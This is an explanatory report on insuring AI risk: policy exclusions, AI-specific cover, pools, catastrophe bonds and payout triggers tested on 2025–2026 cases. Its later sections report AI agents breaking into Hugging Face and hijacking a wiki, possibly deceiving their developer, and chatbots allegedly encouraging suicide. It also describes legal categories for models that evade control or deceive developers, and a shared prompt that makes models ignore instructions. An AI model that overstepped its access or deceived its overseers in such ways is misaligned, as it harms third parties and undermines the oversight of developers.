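Suppose a furniture shop uses a chatbot to write assembly instructions, and a badly assembled bookcase falls on a customer. An insurer that has added CG 40 47 to the shop's policy can refuse the claim, but one that has added only CG 40 48 has to treat it like any other. The outcome is less clear if an employee rewrote half of the instructions, because CG 40 47 excludes harm "arising out of" generative AI. Lyons expects disputes over how broadly such wording applies.

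The insurer W.R. Berkley went further and proposed excluding any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. CSIS points out that a plaintiff's lawyer could then remove the defendant's cover by mentioning AI in the complaint. But plaintiffs usually want the defendant to be insured, so their lawyers might leave AI out of complaints, which would make AI losses even harder to count.

More than 60 insurance groups have filed for AI exclusions, and state regulators had approved over 80% of the requests by April 2026. But insurers that file for an exclusion may not use it. AIG, for example, says it has no current plans to apply its exclusion, and nobody will know how many insurers have applied theirs until businesses renew their policies. Future exclusions may be broader, since ISO confirmed in July that it was drafting exclusions for AI agents.

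A chart in the Geneva Association's 2025 report compares 14 kinds of AI risk with eight kinds of business insurance. It marks 90 of the 112 combinations as excluded, nine as limited and 13 as available. These counts probably overstate the gap in cover, because a business needs only one of its policies to cover a loss. Insurance remained available, for example, for data breaches, discrimination in hiring and bodily injury caused by a faulty AI product.

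### The few policies written for AI

Some insurers now sell cover that names AI explicitly, usually on the condition that they can check the customer's systems.

| Seller | What it covers | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Munich Re, since 2018 | Results that fall below an agreed accuracy or error rate | Buyer and insurer agree the target in advance |
| AXA XL, since 2024 | Data poisoning, infringement of usage rights, breaches of the EU's AI Act | Buyer develops or runs its own generative model |
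| Armilla, since 2025 | Poor performance, made-up answers, regulatory breaches | Continuing checks of model quality |
| Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) | Failures of AI agents | Certification against a safety standard, with quarterly outside tests |
| Testudo, since January 2026 | Lawsuits over generative AI | The claim arrives while the policy is in force |

Munich Re's policy comes closest to a parametric one, because a measured result triggers it. If the parties agreed that a tool should assess 95% of mortgage applications correctly and it managed only 91%, the cover would apply whatever the reason for the shortfall. The Geneva Association's report *Gen AI Risks for Businesses* (Jia, Eling and Wang, 2025) mentions that other insurers are testing triggers that pay a preset sum when a specific AI failure occurs.

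AXA XL's condition excludes businesses that use a service such as ChatGPT. These businesses are the largest group of potential buyers, and insurers can learn the least about the models they depend on. Coverage limits are also low. Armilla's is $25 million per customer, and AIUC's, the highest in this part of the market, is $50 million. AIUC employs Trout, whose report argues that limits in the billions are achievable by 2030 if insurers share data and standards.

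Jia and colleagues surveyed 600 people who make or influence corporate insurance decisions in China, France, Germany, Japan, the UK and the US. More than 90% saw a need for insurance against AI risks, and over two thirds said they would pay at least 10% more in premiums for it. Interest was strongest among firms that used AI heavily or had already suffered a serious failure, so the keenest buyers may also be the riskiest to insure.

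An extra 10% in premium does not buy much AI cover. Suppose, using invented figures, that a firm pays $200,000 a year for its liability policies and would pay $20,000 more for $10 million of AI cover, or 0.2% of the sum insured. If the insurer charges 2.5 times the expected loss, that loss can be no more than 0.08% of the sum insured a year. This is equivalent to one total loss in 1,250 years, and no insurer has the data to support an estimate that low.

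Saying yes in a survey also doesn't commit a business to buying insurance. Neil Kessler, who runs the insurance broker CRC Specialty, thinks businesses recognise the risk but that it may take real losses before they find room in their budgets (Snape, 2026, *It may take real losses to sell AI insurance*).

### What frontier developers cannot buy

Frontier developers need far more cover. OpenAI had secured up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks by October 2025, according to a Financial Times report cited by CSIS. That maximum is a fifth of what Anthropic agreed to pay in its copyright settlement.

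Anthropic warned in its October 2026 share prospectus that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed the capacity of the insurance market, and disclosed that insurance had not fully paid for the $1.5 billion settlement, according to Sellers (2026) in *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*. The company also reported rising costs for directors' liability cover and some uncapped promises to compensate others.

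Companies list even unlikely risks in a prospectus, partly to protect themselves from later lawsuits, so the warning is weak evidence of how likely such an incident is. The settlement is better evidence because it was an actual loss that insurance did not fully cover.

OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly considered captives, which are insurance companies that a firm owns to cover itself. A captive can set money aside and buy reinsurance, but the money still comes from the developer, so captives don't increase the total amount the insurance market can pay.

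### What CSIS would change

CSIS is concerned that businesses will avoid AI if they can't insure it. To address the lack of data, it proposes starting with an anonymous incident database at NIST, the US standards agency. The database would be modeled on the aviation reporting system that NASA has run since 1976, which gives pilots some protection from enforcement when they report near misses. Companies would have to report severe incidents in healthcare and critical infrastructure. Illinois already requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours.

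The think tank also wants state regulators to agree on how broad exclusions may be and to set a deadline for insurers to declare whether each policy covers AI. Lloyd's did this for cyber from 2019. The rule would probably produce more exclusions at first, but buyers would learn about the gap before they had a claim.

The CSIS paper proposes that licensed outside bodies verify companies' AI systems, so that insurers need not rely only on what their customers tell them. Connecticut has passed a law to license up to five such bodies from July 2027. The idea comes from Fathom, a nonprofit that sponsored the paper, so CSIS's endorsement is not independent. The paper also proposes preparing a federal backstop now and introducing it in stages.

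The legal scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey think worries about insuring AI will prove exaggerated, since existing policies already pay some claims and a dedicated market should develop as one did for cyber risk. The new policies support this view, although their low limits do not. Better data would help insurers price frequent, unconnected losses, but it would help much less with a single failure that affects thousands of customers.

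### How one failure becomes thousands of claims

Trout and colleagues report that three providers are behind more than 80% of deployments. A defect in one model could therefore lead to wrong medical advice in thousands of clinics or the rejection of suitable applicants at thousands of employers. Risk & Insurance's *AI Liability Is No Longer a Future Problem for Risk Managers* notes that the claims could also fall under several kinds of insurance at once. Spreading business across those kinds of insurance would then not protect an insurer.

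CSIS considers this worse than cyber risk because a breach at one company does not automatically spread to others with the same software. But one CrowdStrike update stopped 8.5 million computers, which suggests the difference is smaller than CSIS claims. AI failures may also go unnoticed, because a model can give wrong answers while appearing to work normally.

Criminals can also exploit weaknesses that businesses share. If they find a prompt that makes a model ignore its instructions, they can try it on every business that uses the model. The time between the disclosure of a software flaw and attackers first using it fell from more than two years in 2018 to about 10 hours in 2026, according to a Gallagher Re analysis cited by CSIS.

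A court ruling can also change the exposure of every AI developer and its insurers in a day. If a high court decided that chatbots are products, claims over past conversations would become stronger, and fixing the models would not change that.

AI agents that deal with one another could fail together even if each works as designed. One company's purchasing agent and another's pricing agent might keep responding to each other until both have made ruinous orders. Trout and colleagues want risk modellers to develop scenarios for such failures, since there is little experience for estimating how often they will happen.

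Backup models and fast repairs can reduce some of these losses. Suppose 1,200 of an insurer's customers use the same model, and a defect costs each of them $20,000 a day. With these invented figures, and ignoring deductibles and limits, the claims would be:

| What happens | Total claims |
|---|---|
| The provider notices at once and takes seven days to fix the defect | $168 million |
| The same, but half the customers switch to a backup model after one day | $96 million |
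| The provider notices at once and fixes the defect in one day | $24 million |
| Nobody notices for 30 days, and the fix then takes one day | $744 million |

A provider that runs its model on its own servers can repair it for every customer at once, without waiting for each of them to install an update. But a faulty update also reaches every customer at once. A backup helps only if it does not share the main model's weakness and the customer knows that the main model has failed.

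Insurers can also track which models their customers use and cap their total exposure to each provider. For now, Trout and colleagues advise insurers to exclude losses that begin with a failure at the model provider. This exclusion would make AI policies safer to sell, but it would leave customers to bear the losses most likely to hit all of them at once.

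## Proposals to pool AI catastrophe risk, 2024 to 2026

If insurers exclude the losses most likely to hit many customers at once, somebody else has to pay for them. In 2024 Trout proposed making frontier developers strictly liable, up to a limit, for events that cause, or could easily have caused, catastrophic losses, and requiring them to insure that liability. Five later proposals add a pool, a bond or a government promise.

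*Reinsuring AI* (Stetler, 2025) proposes combining compulsory private insurance for frontier developers with an industry pool and federal reinsurance. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) would make developers share any damages that one of them cannot pay. Afroze wants separate pools for sectors that use AI, modelled on the shipowners' clubs. Trout and colleagues want developers to form a mutual insurer with a government backstop. *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (Reti and Weil, 2026) would have developers sell catastrophe bonds.

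| | Who pays in | Who gets the money | What releases it | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three tiers (Stetler) | Frontier developers, then the federal government | People the developers harm | Claims for liability | Federal reinsurance takes the largest losses |
| Shared residual liability (Friedman) | The other frontier developers | People one developer has harmed | Damages above what that developer can pay | The whole excess |
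| Sector pools (Afroze) | Suppliers and users of AI in finance, recruitment and healthcare | People their systems harm | The pool accepts a claim, without proof of fault | $50 million per pool, $500 million for all pools, reinsurance above |
| Developers' mutual (Trout and colleagues) | Frontier developers, then the government | People the developers harm | Claims for liability | About $2 billion or more per developer in Trout's 2025 version |
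| Catastrophe bonds (Reti and Weil) | Bond investors, whom the developers pay yearly | Developers, to pay for the harm | A court award, a measured event or an industry-wide loss total | $350–500 million at first |

Only the bonds could be parametric. The other schemes depend on somebody assessing a claim first.

### Four ways to share liability

Stetler's middle tier would cover recurring AI losses that fall short of a catastrophe, whereas the reactor operators' shared layer exists for severe accidents. Eligibility rules would make safety practices a condition of cover and could change along with the technology. Such a pool would probably collect useful claims data, but recurring losses are also the ones that private insurers are most likely to cover without help. The federal tier would provide most of the cover that the market can't.

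Friedman's scheme is partly modeled on the state funds that pay policyholders when an insurer fails. If a developer caused $30 billion of damage and could pay $12 billion before running out of money, the other four developers would owe the remaining $18 billion. If a formula set their shares at 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, they would pay $7.2 billion, $5.4 billion, $3.6 billion and $1.8 billion.

Friedman would base each firm's share on its riskiness, estimated from its computing power, model size and AI revenue, much as the US deposit insurer assesses banks. These inputs mostly measure a developer's size, so two developers of the same size would owe the same amount even if one were far more careful, unless the formula also scored their safety work.

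If the other firms pay only after the responsible firm has run out of money, that firm stays exposed for as long as possible. But if it goes bankrupt, its staff and technology could end up with a less scrupulous rival, so Friedman also considers starting the other firms' payments at a fixed threshold, or treating them as loans to the responsible firm. Friedman accepts that any version of the scheme would have little effect if courts rarely find developers liable.

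Afroze's pools would include businesses that use AI. Joining would be compulsory for the larger suppliers and for any organisation that used AI on a large enough scale, for instance to make more than 10,000 employment decisions a year. Injured people would claim directly from the pool, which could then recover the money from any member that had been negligent or had broken the pool's rules. If a diagnostic system caused $700 million of harm, the healthcare pool would pay the first $50 million, all the sector pools together the next $450 million, and reinsurers the last $200 million.

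This would bring in many more members than a pool of developers, but not necessarily many more independent risks. Unlike a collision between ships, a fault in a widely used model could affect lenders, hospitals and recruiters in the same week. Pools that had agreed to share losses above $50 million would then all have losses from the same event. Leung and colleagues think member-owned insurers are most plausible where members have similar exposures. Similar exposures make the risk easier to price, but also make simultaneous losses more likely.

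In Trout and colleagues' proposal, private insurers would pay first and the government last, with the mutual, catastrophe bonds and a version of Friedman's shared liability paying in between. They expect private markets to cover catastrophes costing up to the low tens of billions of dollars, but consider losses above $50 billion nearly uninsurable without the government. In return for its backing, the government could charge premiums and require better security and more openness. It could also give insurers summary scores from its classified tests of AI models.

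Developers are unlikely to organise a mutual on their own. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout suggests requiring a few of them to carry $2 billion or more of cover each for specific catastrophes. If they didn't form a mutual to provide it, the government would make the insurance industry set up a joint pool, which would charge them more. Trout gathered from conversations with insurers that a few might sell a developer up to a few hundred million dollars of cover for 6–10% of the limit a year, and expects insurers not to offer much more than $500 million. Ordinary cyber cover typically costs 0.05–0.5% of the limit. At 6–10%, $2 billion of cover would cost each developer $120–200 million a year, which Trout thinks the largest could afford.

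A federal backstop could supply the most money, in Leung and colleagues' view, but it has the weakest political prospects because no large AI loss has yet forced governments and insurers to act. CSIS's plan to prepare one in advance could save time, since Congress took 14 months after the 2001 attacks to pass the terrorism insurance law.

### What $50 million a year would buy

Reti and Weil's January 2026 essay in AI Frontiers is the only one of the five proposals with a price based on an expected loss. Developers would sponsor the bonds and pay investors a yearly return.

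Developers already spend hundreds of millions of dollars a year on safety research and compliance, so Reti and Weil find it plausible that each would pay about $10 million for cover, or $50 million across five developers. The yearly price is 10–14% of the sum insured, made up of a 2% expected loss plus four to six times that amount for uncertainty. At those rates, $50 million buys $357–500 million of cover.

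The arithmetic holds, but the 2% is Reti and Weil's own estimate, and they cite no loss record, model or survey for it. If investors believed 5% instead and wanted the same margin for uncertainty, the price would rise to 25–35% and $50 million would buy only $143–200 million of cover. The 6–10% premium that insurers mentioned to Trout offers a loose check, since it implies an expected loss of 1.2–3.3% at pricing multiples of three to five. But insurers who name a high price out of caution may have no particular probability in mind.

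Reti and Weil compare their multiple of four to six with a range of roughly two to five for past catastrophe bonds, taken from Artemis data. The two ranges are not quite comparable, because Reti and Weil add the expected loss on top of theirs. With that included, their full price is five to seven times the expected loss.

| | Expected loss | Yearly price | Pricing multiple | Cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
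| Jamaica's hurricane bond, 2026 | 2.48% | 6.75% | 2.7 | $200 million |
| Beazley's cyber bond, late 2025 | 1.2% | 8.3% | 6.8 | $300 million |
| Proposed AI bonds | 2% | 10–14% | 5–7 | $350–500 million |

At Jamaica's multiple, the AI cover would cost about 5.4% a year, so $50 million would buy more than $900 million of cover. Beazley's bond is the closer comparison because it also covers a technological risk with a short record. Based on that bond, 10–14% a year seems a reasonable guess, provided investors accept the 2% estimate.

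The amount of cover is a bigger problem than the price. Trout and colleagues describe a catastrophe with about $100 billion of direct damage, which could cost the US economy several trillion dollars if it set off a slowdown. The proposed bonds would cover at most 0.5% of the direct damage. Reti and Weil call their figure a floor and think the market could reach $3–5 billion within years, which would still cover only 3–5%. Covering all $100 billion at their price would cost $10–14 billion a year and require more money than investors now hold in all catastrophe bonds.

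Developers could pay for more than the essay assumes. Trout and colleagues cite a projection that technology companies will spend about $400 billion a year on AI infrastructure. The five developers' combined $50 million would cover a little over an hour of that spending.

### Five members and one shared cause

A pool can be cheaper than a bond if its members' large losses don't fall in the same year. Suppose five developers each buy $100 million of cover, and each has a 2% chance every year of a loss that uses all of it. The pool pays out an average of $10 million a year.

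If the losses are independent, the chance that two or more developers have one in the same year is

1 − 0.98⁵ − 5 × 0.02 × 0.98⁴ ≈ 0.38%,

or about one year in 260. To survive all but the worst year in 200, the pool needs only one member's limit, $100 million.

Now suppose that half of each member's risk comes from a cause common to all five, such as a way of bypassing safeguards that works on every model. All five then claim at once in one year out of 100, so the pool needs $500 million. As in the Caribbean example, the table assumes that whoever supplies this money wants 6% a year for putting it at risk. The table leaves out running costs.

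| | Losses independent | Half of each member's risk shared |
|---|---|---|
| Average yearly claims | $10 million | $10 million |
| Money needed for the worst year in 200 | $100 million | $500 million |
| Yearly cost of that money at 6% | $6 million | $30 million |
| Total premiums | $16 million | $40 million |
| Price as a share of the limit | 3.2% | 8% |
| Pricing multiple | 1.6 | 4 |

A developer that set aside $100 million for itself would also face a cost of 8%, so in the right-hand column pooling saves nothing.

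The pool needs enough capital to pay all five limits once the annual chance of the common cause exceeds 1 in 200. This requires the shared part to be just over a quarter of each member's 2% risk, rather than half. Slightly below that point, capital for two limits is enough. Nobody has the data to tell whether real developers are above or below it.

A pool with so few members also leaves each one with a large share of any loss. The owners of 95 US reactors could cover $2.5 billion of damage by paying about $26 million per reactor. If one of five AI developers left the same sum unpaid, the other four would owe $625 million each.

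Supporters of a mutual value it for oversight as well as for spreading risk. Five members are few enough to watch one another closely, and Trout argues that insurers put more effort into preventing losses when they have a few large policies than when they have many small ones. Friedman points out that many of the largest US law firms insure one another through mutuals despite competing for clients. Oversight is a good reason to have a mutual, but with so few members, most of the money for a large catastrophe would have to come from elsewhere.

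### Pricing a technology that keeps changing

If the length of the tasks AI agents can complete alone keeps doubling every four months, it will grow eightfold during a one-year policy and about 4,000-fold during a four-year bond like Jamaica's. A risk estimate made at the start of either could be badly out of date by the end.

Weil (2026), in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, replies that insurers already handle businesses that change. Liability policies usually last a year and cover a company's operations as a whole, so an AI policy need not name a particular model. A large new training run, a decision to release a model's weights, or capabilities beyond those the insurer had tested would lead it to reassess the risk and perhaps change the price.

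That answer works better for a policy than for a bond, because bond investors can't take their money back when the developer trains a more capable model. Reti and Weil would let part of the developer's payment rise or fall with a safety score, which would partly compensate investors for the change. An AI bond would probably also need a short term, like Hannover Re's one-year cloud outage bonds.

Weil accepts that insurers won't price the most extreme risks correctly. Once a disaster is large enough to bankrupt an insurer, the insurer loses nothing more if the damage reaches $100 billion, and competition gives it little reason to charge for disasters that will probably never happen. A bond does a little better because the investors' money is already in trust, but they can't lose more than they put in either. The price of a $500 million bond would reflect the chance of an event large enough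 to trigger it, but would barely reflect the chance of one 200 times as costly. For the most extreme risks, Weil favours shared liability, a public backstop, and punitive damages after near misses.

A lack of loss data makes pooling AI risk harder. Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026), in *We Don’t Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, suggest copying an exercise that the US Treasury runs as part of its terrorism insurance programme. Each year the Treasury describes an imaginary attack, and all but the smallest insurers in the programme must estimate what they and the government would pay. In the 2026 version, terrorists crash a hijacked cargo plane into data centres in Virginia while a cyberattack disables a large cloud provider for up to a week. Another scenario, an attack on nuclear power plants, produced estimated losses of more than $240 billion.

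An AI version of the exercise would be cheap, since the whole terrorism programme costs the Treasury $4–7 million a year to run. It would show insurers how far a single failure could spread through their policies. Trout's review of past catastrophes suggests that insurers price rare dangers fairly well once they have thought about them, as with nuclear accidents, but badly when they haven't, as with terrorism before 2001. But the exercise estimates only how much an event would cost, not how often it would happen, so it could not improve on Reti and Weil's figure of 2%.

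### What developers know and investors don't

*Investigating an Insurance for AI Startup*, a post by prospective founders on the Effective Altruism Forum, ruled out frontier developers as customers. It argued that most of them are large enough to do without insurance and that they know much more about their own models than an insurer could. An insurer with that disadvantage should also worry that a developer would be especially keen to buy if it privately thought its next model was dangerous.

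Reti and Weil propose a Catastrophic Risk Index, an independent score of each developer's safety practices that would set part of the price of that developer's bonds. To sell bonds, developers would have to publish risk measures and submit to outside audits. The index would draw on tests of AI models for dangerous abilities and behaviour, run by organisations such as METR and Apollo Research. Reti and Weil add that if nobody bought the bonds at a plausible price, that would suggest the risk was higher than developers or regulators had assumed.

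Trout and colleagues are sceptical that a bond market could reveal by itself how large the risk is, because investors know so little about the product. Somebody would first have to measure the risk, which would be expensive. Weak demand would also be hard to interpret, since investors might think a catastrophe is likely or might be unable to judge how likely it is.

The index also has to be compiled honestly. Reti and Weil liken it to credit ratings. Six months later, writing alone, Weil warned that safety auditors whom developers choose and pay would have the same conflict of interest that discredited the rating agencies after the 2008 financial crisis. The warning applies equally to the people who compile an index. They would have a stronger reason to be accurate if the investors, who lose money when the index is wrong, chose and paid them.

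A mutual starts with better information because its members understand the technology and could lend it their engineers, as nuclear operators do. But the members are also rivals, so they would have to trust one another with sensitive details and might need an exemption from competition law. Trout judges that the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' existing industry body, has "a very long way to go" before it resembles the nuclear industry's inspectorate.

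Insurers that can't tell careful developers from careless ones can still base premiums on the scale of each developer's business and the sectors where customers use its models. Trout thinks even this would help, because developers may be releasing products faster and more widely than is good for society, and a premium that grew with use would make them pay for some of the risk.

### Losses that arrive with a fall in AI shares

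Reti and Weil acknowledge that an AI disaster large enough to trigger a bond, unlike a hurricane, would probably also bring down the shares of AI companies. Few investors could avoid those losses. Trout and colleagues cite an estimate that the leading AI companies account for about three-quarters of the S&P 500's returns since ChatGPT was released.

Reti and Weil suggest that investors could buy the bonds and also bet against technology shares, so that the bet would pay if a disaster wiped out the bond. This would work in some cases, but betting against shares loses money while they rise, and would have lost a lot in recent years. Investors would want a higher return on the bond to make up for those losses. The hedge could also fail if the disaster triggered the bond without hurting share prices much.

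The link with share prices is more dangerous for schemes that collect money after the event. A bond's principal is in trust before anything goes wrong, but Friedman's scheme would require AI developers to pay billions of dollars just after a disaster had reduced their value and perhaps their customers' trust. A mutual would have the same problem if it relied on extra contributions from its members. Nuclear operators face this problem too, but a utility that loses one reactor can still sell electricity from its other plants.

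### Would cover make developers careless?

Moral hazard grows with the amount of cover, and Trout's 2025 paper considers when insurers' efforts to prevent losses outweigh it. That depends first on how distorted companies' incentives are without insurance, because insurers can improve matters only if companies currently take too little care.

Trout finds several distortions among frontier developers. The threat of a lawsuit stops deterring a company once the damages exceed what it can pay. Developers are racing for market share, and one developer's safety research benefits rivals that didn't pay for it. A disaster caused by one developer's carelessness would damage the reputation of all of them, but that developer would bear only part of the harm.

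The evidence is mixed on whether insurers would help prevent harm. Cover for small, frequent pollution seems to have had little benefit and may sometimes have made firms more careless, while cover for catastrophic pollution, such as oil spills and leaking storage tanks, seems to have reduced harm. Some cyber insurers have helped clients hire lawyers who keep damaging findings private, which reduces liability without preventing further breaches. Nearly all the prominent successes involve mutual insurers, whose members gain directly when losses fall.

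Trout concludes from this record that the design of a legal insurance requirement matters more than having one. If the law made many AI companies buy about $100 million of general cover and allowed exclusions, insurers would exclude catastrophes. The largest developers would use their own captive insurers, which have no interest in disciplining their owners. A better law would apply only to a few frontier developers, require a much larger amount of cover solely for catastrophes, and rule out captives. Strict liability would also help, because an insurer that can't avoid paying by disputing fault has more reason to prevent the accident.

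Friedman has a different reply to the moral hazard objection, which is that developers who had to pay for one another's disasters would have a strong reason to stop rivals from taking reckless risks. The nuclear industry's experience counts against this. Congress made operators share liability in 1975, but Trout notes that they did not create a mutual or an effective safety body until after Three Mile Island, when they began paying premiums up front. The chance of a large bill seems to have changed their behaviour less than an actual accident and yearly premiums did.

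A yearly charge also has to be large enough for developers to notice. Suppose the safest developer paid 10% a year for $100 million of bond cover and the least safe paid 14%. The safest would pay $4 million a year less, a small sum for companies that spend hundreds of millions on safety and compliance. With $2 billion of cover, the same price difference would be worth $80 million a year.

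## Triggers for AI incidents, tested on the cases of 2025 and 2026

The price of an AI catastrophe bond depends on what would make it pay. Reti and Weil's AI Frontiers essay considers three triggers. A court award measures harm accurately, but it would take years, leaving victims unpaid and investors unsure whether they had lost their money. A measured event, such as an AI system gaining access to resources beyond a set limit, would release money much sooner, if someone can find an event that reliably signals a catastrophe. Using total AI losses across the industry would avoid arguments about which company was to blame, but developers would share the cost of one another's failures, so each would have less reason to be careful.

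Reti and Weil expect early bonds to mix these designs. In their example, a specified technical failure moves money into escrow, an account held by a third party, and a court's finding of liability releases it. Two other possible triggers are hours of downtime, as in cloud outage cover, and reports to a public authority, as in the pandemic bond.

### Six contracts

The table gives each trigger a sample contract with invented terms.

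| Trigger | What the contract pays | Likely buyer | Who supplies the reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outage | $20,000 an hour once a named model provider has been down for three hours | A firm that relies on the model | A monitoring company |
| Official incident | $100 million when a developer reports a serious incident under California or EU rules | A developer | The developer |
| Industry losses | $100 million when insured AI losses from one event pass $500 million | An insurer | A firm that estimates losses |
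| Measured act | $100 million when a developer's AI system takes over outside resources worth more than $1 million | A developer | An auditor with access to the logs |
| Court award | $100 million when a court awards more than $100 million for harm by the developer's AI | A developer | The court |
| Escrow | $100 million, set aside after the measured act and released when a court finds the developer liable | A developer | The auditor, then the court |

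The second contract relies on laws that make companies report serious incidents. California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, covers frontier developers. They must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, an entry in a database of AI laws. If people are in imminent danger, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Four kinds of event count:

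- Somebody steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights, and a person dies or suffers injury.
- A developer loses control of a model, and a person dies or suffers injury.
- A model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. It must have helped with a weapon of mass destruction, evaded control, or carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without human oversight.
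- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test meant to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires companies that supply "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to report serious incidents within 15 days. The deadline is 10 days after a death and two days after serious disruption to critical infrastructure. The EU has postponed its duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), so these reports probably could not trigger a payout yet. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models can sign a separate code of practice, which requires reports within five days for cybersecurity breaches and 15 days for serious harm to health, rights,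 property or the environment, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*.

### Four cases

The first case is a hypothetical 15-hour outage at a model provider, about as long as the Amazon Web Services outage in October 2025. The other three are real, and the table applies every contract and reporting rule as if it had already been in force when they happened.

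| | 15-hour model outage | Hugging Face intrusion, July 2026 | Chatbot death suits | $1.5 billion copyright settlement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outage | Fires | No | No | No |
| Official incident | Probably not | Not in California | Unclear | No |
| Industry losses | Unlikely | No | Only if the contract adds many cases together | Perhaps |
| Measured act | No | Depends on the wording | No | No |
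| Court award | No | Not so far | Only after a very large judgment | No, because the parties settled |
| Escrow | No | Money set aside at most | No | No |

Only one of the 24 pairings pays without any argument. These are the ones that pay or might:

| Case and trigger | How soon | Who gets the money | How well it matches the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model outage, hours of downtime | Within days | Firms that rely on the model | $240,000 each, which is close if the hourly sum suits the firm |
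| Hugging Face, measured act | About six weeks | OpenAI | Badly, since Hugging Face bore the loss |
| Hugging Face, escrow | Set aside in six weeks, released years later | OpenAI, to pay what it owes | Better, but the sum is still fixed |
| Death suits, official incident | Within about 15 days of the developer learning of the death | The developer | Badly, since it owes the family nothing yet |
| Death suits, court award | Years | The developer | Only by luck, since the award could be any size above $100 million |
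| Copyright, industry losses | Months after the settlement | The insurer that bought the cover | Unknown, since insurers paid only part of the settlement |

#### The outage

A monitoring company can time a model's outage from outside, as it can for a cloud service, by sending the model test questions every minute. Downtime is harder to define for a model than for a cloud region, because an overloaded provider may answer slowly, reject one request in three, or switch customers to a weaker model without telling them. If the contract counts an hour as downtime only when more than half the test questions go unanswered, a firm that loses 40% of its requests all day receives no payout.

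The outage would not set off most of the other triggers. It would injure nobody unless a hospital or utility depended on the model, and the best estimate of insured losses from the Amazon failure was about $40 million, far below $500 million.

#### Hugging Face

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July 2026, and five days later OpenAI revealed that its own agents were responsible. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, compared the breach with California's four categories of reportable incident, which New York and Illinois have copied into their own laws. Three of the categories require injury, death or enormous damage. The fourth covers models that deceive their developers, and whether the breach fits it is arguable. The agents may have deceived OpenAI, or they may just have used every available means to finish a task. The test was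 not designed to provoke deception, so the exception for such tests arguably doesn't apply. But the category also requires evidence of a greater risk of catastrophe, which is hard to find in a breach that did limited financial harm and hurt nobody. In August a state official told legislators that the breach "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reports.

Whether the measured-act contract pays depends on how it values resources. The total might be a few thousand dollars if it counts only the computing time the agents used during their four days inside Hugging Face, or far above $1 million if it counts everything within their reach. If the contract did pay, the $100 million would go to OpenAI. Hugging Face had asked OpenAI for that much in computing power, but the payout would not have obliged OpenAI to hand over any of it.

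A simpler contract could pay after any break-in by a developer's AI, but it would be too expensive. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin 2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar incidents within days of OpenAI. That makes at least three of the five developers that Reti and Weil imagine as bond sponsors. If 2026 were a typical year, the expected loss would be at least 60% of the sum insured, and a premium of 1.7 times that loss would exceed the payout. A higher threshold for payment would make the price reasonable, but the insurer would have no past events to price from.

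Escrow would keep the money out of OpenAI's hands until a court ruled. California's attorney general sued OpenAI on 16 November, four months after the disclosure, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). The attorney general wants a judge to treat the company's practices as a public nuisance, order changes and make it give up profits. A win for the state would not by itself compensate Hugging Face, so the ruling that releases the escrowed money might have to come from a different case.

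A bond's money is already in trust, but escrow keeps it from going back to investors if the bond matures before the court rules. Holding $100 million for four years at 6% a year would cost $24 million, and Reti and Weil leave open who would pay.

#### The deaths and the books

In November 2025 seven families sued frontier developers, alleging that the companies' chatbots had induced psychosis and encouraged suicide. Under California's law a single death counts if it follows from "loss of control", which the law does not define. A developer could fairly doubt that the phrase covers a chatbot that encourages a user to die, because the chatbot is still operating inside the product the developer released. The EU code's category of serious harm to health fits more naturally. Under either rule, the payout would go to the company the family is suing.

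The copyright settlement, the largest known AI payment, exceeds California's $1 billion threshold. But the harm came from the developer's use of pirated books, and no model attacked anyone or evaded control, so the case may not be an AI incident.

The court-award contract would not pay in this case either, because Anthropic settled. If the contract counted settlements, a developer that could end a different lawsuit for $90 million could instead offer $101 million, pass the $100 million threshold and collect $100 million from the insurer. Liability insurers guard against this by reserving the right to approve settlements, but then somebody has to examine the claim, and a parametric contract is meant to avoid that work.

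### Reports that developers write themselves

Under California's law, the developer decides whether an event counts as a serious incident. It then reports the date, why the event qualifies, a short description and whether the model was in internal use. The Office of Emergency Services reviews the report, but the law doesn't require it to certify anything. In the EU, the supplier of a high-risk system also decides whether the system caused the harm. The Treasury, rather than the insured company, certifies terrorist attacks, though the process is slow and political.

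Investors could not easily check the reports either. California exempts them from its public-records law, and the state's first summary, due from January 2027, will be anonymous and aggregated. A bond would have to require the developer to hand over a copy. Developers might resist, because a copy could help people suing them. The European Commission says that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, but the law firm act legal, in its commentary *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, doubts whether that will hold in practice.

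Insurance also changes what a developer gains by reporting. Breaches of California's law carry fines of up to $1 million each, according to CalMatters (2025). Suppose that disclosing a borderline event would cost the developer $30 million in lawsuits and lost customers. Without insurance, the fine is a weak reason to disclose. With the $100 million contract, the developer comes out $70 million ahead by reporting, and it has an incentive to describe the event as severely as it can defend. This would please regulators but alarm investors, as would a pandemic payout that rewards a government for finding more cases. A $20 million payout would remove most of this incentive, since the developer would still lose $10 million by reporting, but it would also encourage less disclosure.

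OpenAI filed a report under the EU's rules after its agents hijacked a German wiki, although nothing was stolen and the incident caused no measurable harm. The Next Web notes that nobody has explained which duty required the report. OpenAI said it had never released the model chiefly responsible for the Hugging Face breach, and the EU's duties apply only to models on the market. A contract that paid on EU reports could therefore have paid $100 million for the wiki incident and nothing for the Hugging Face breach.

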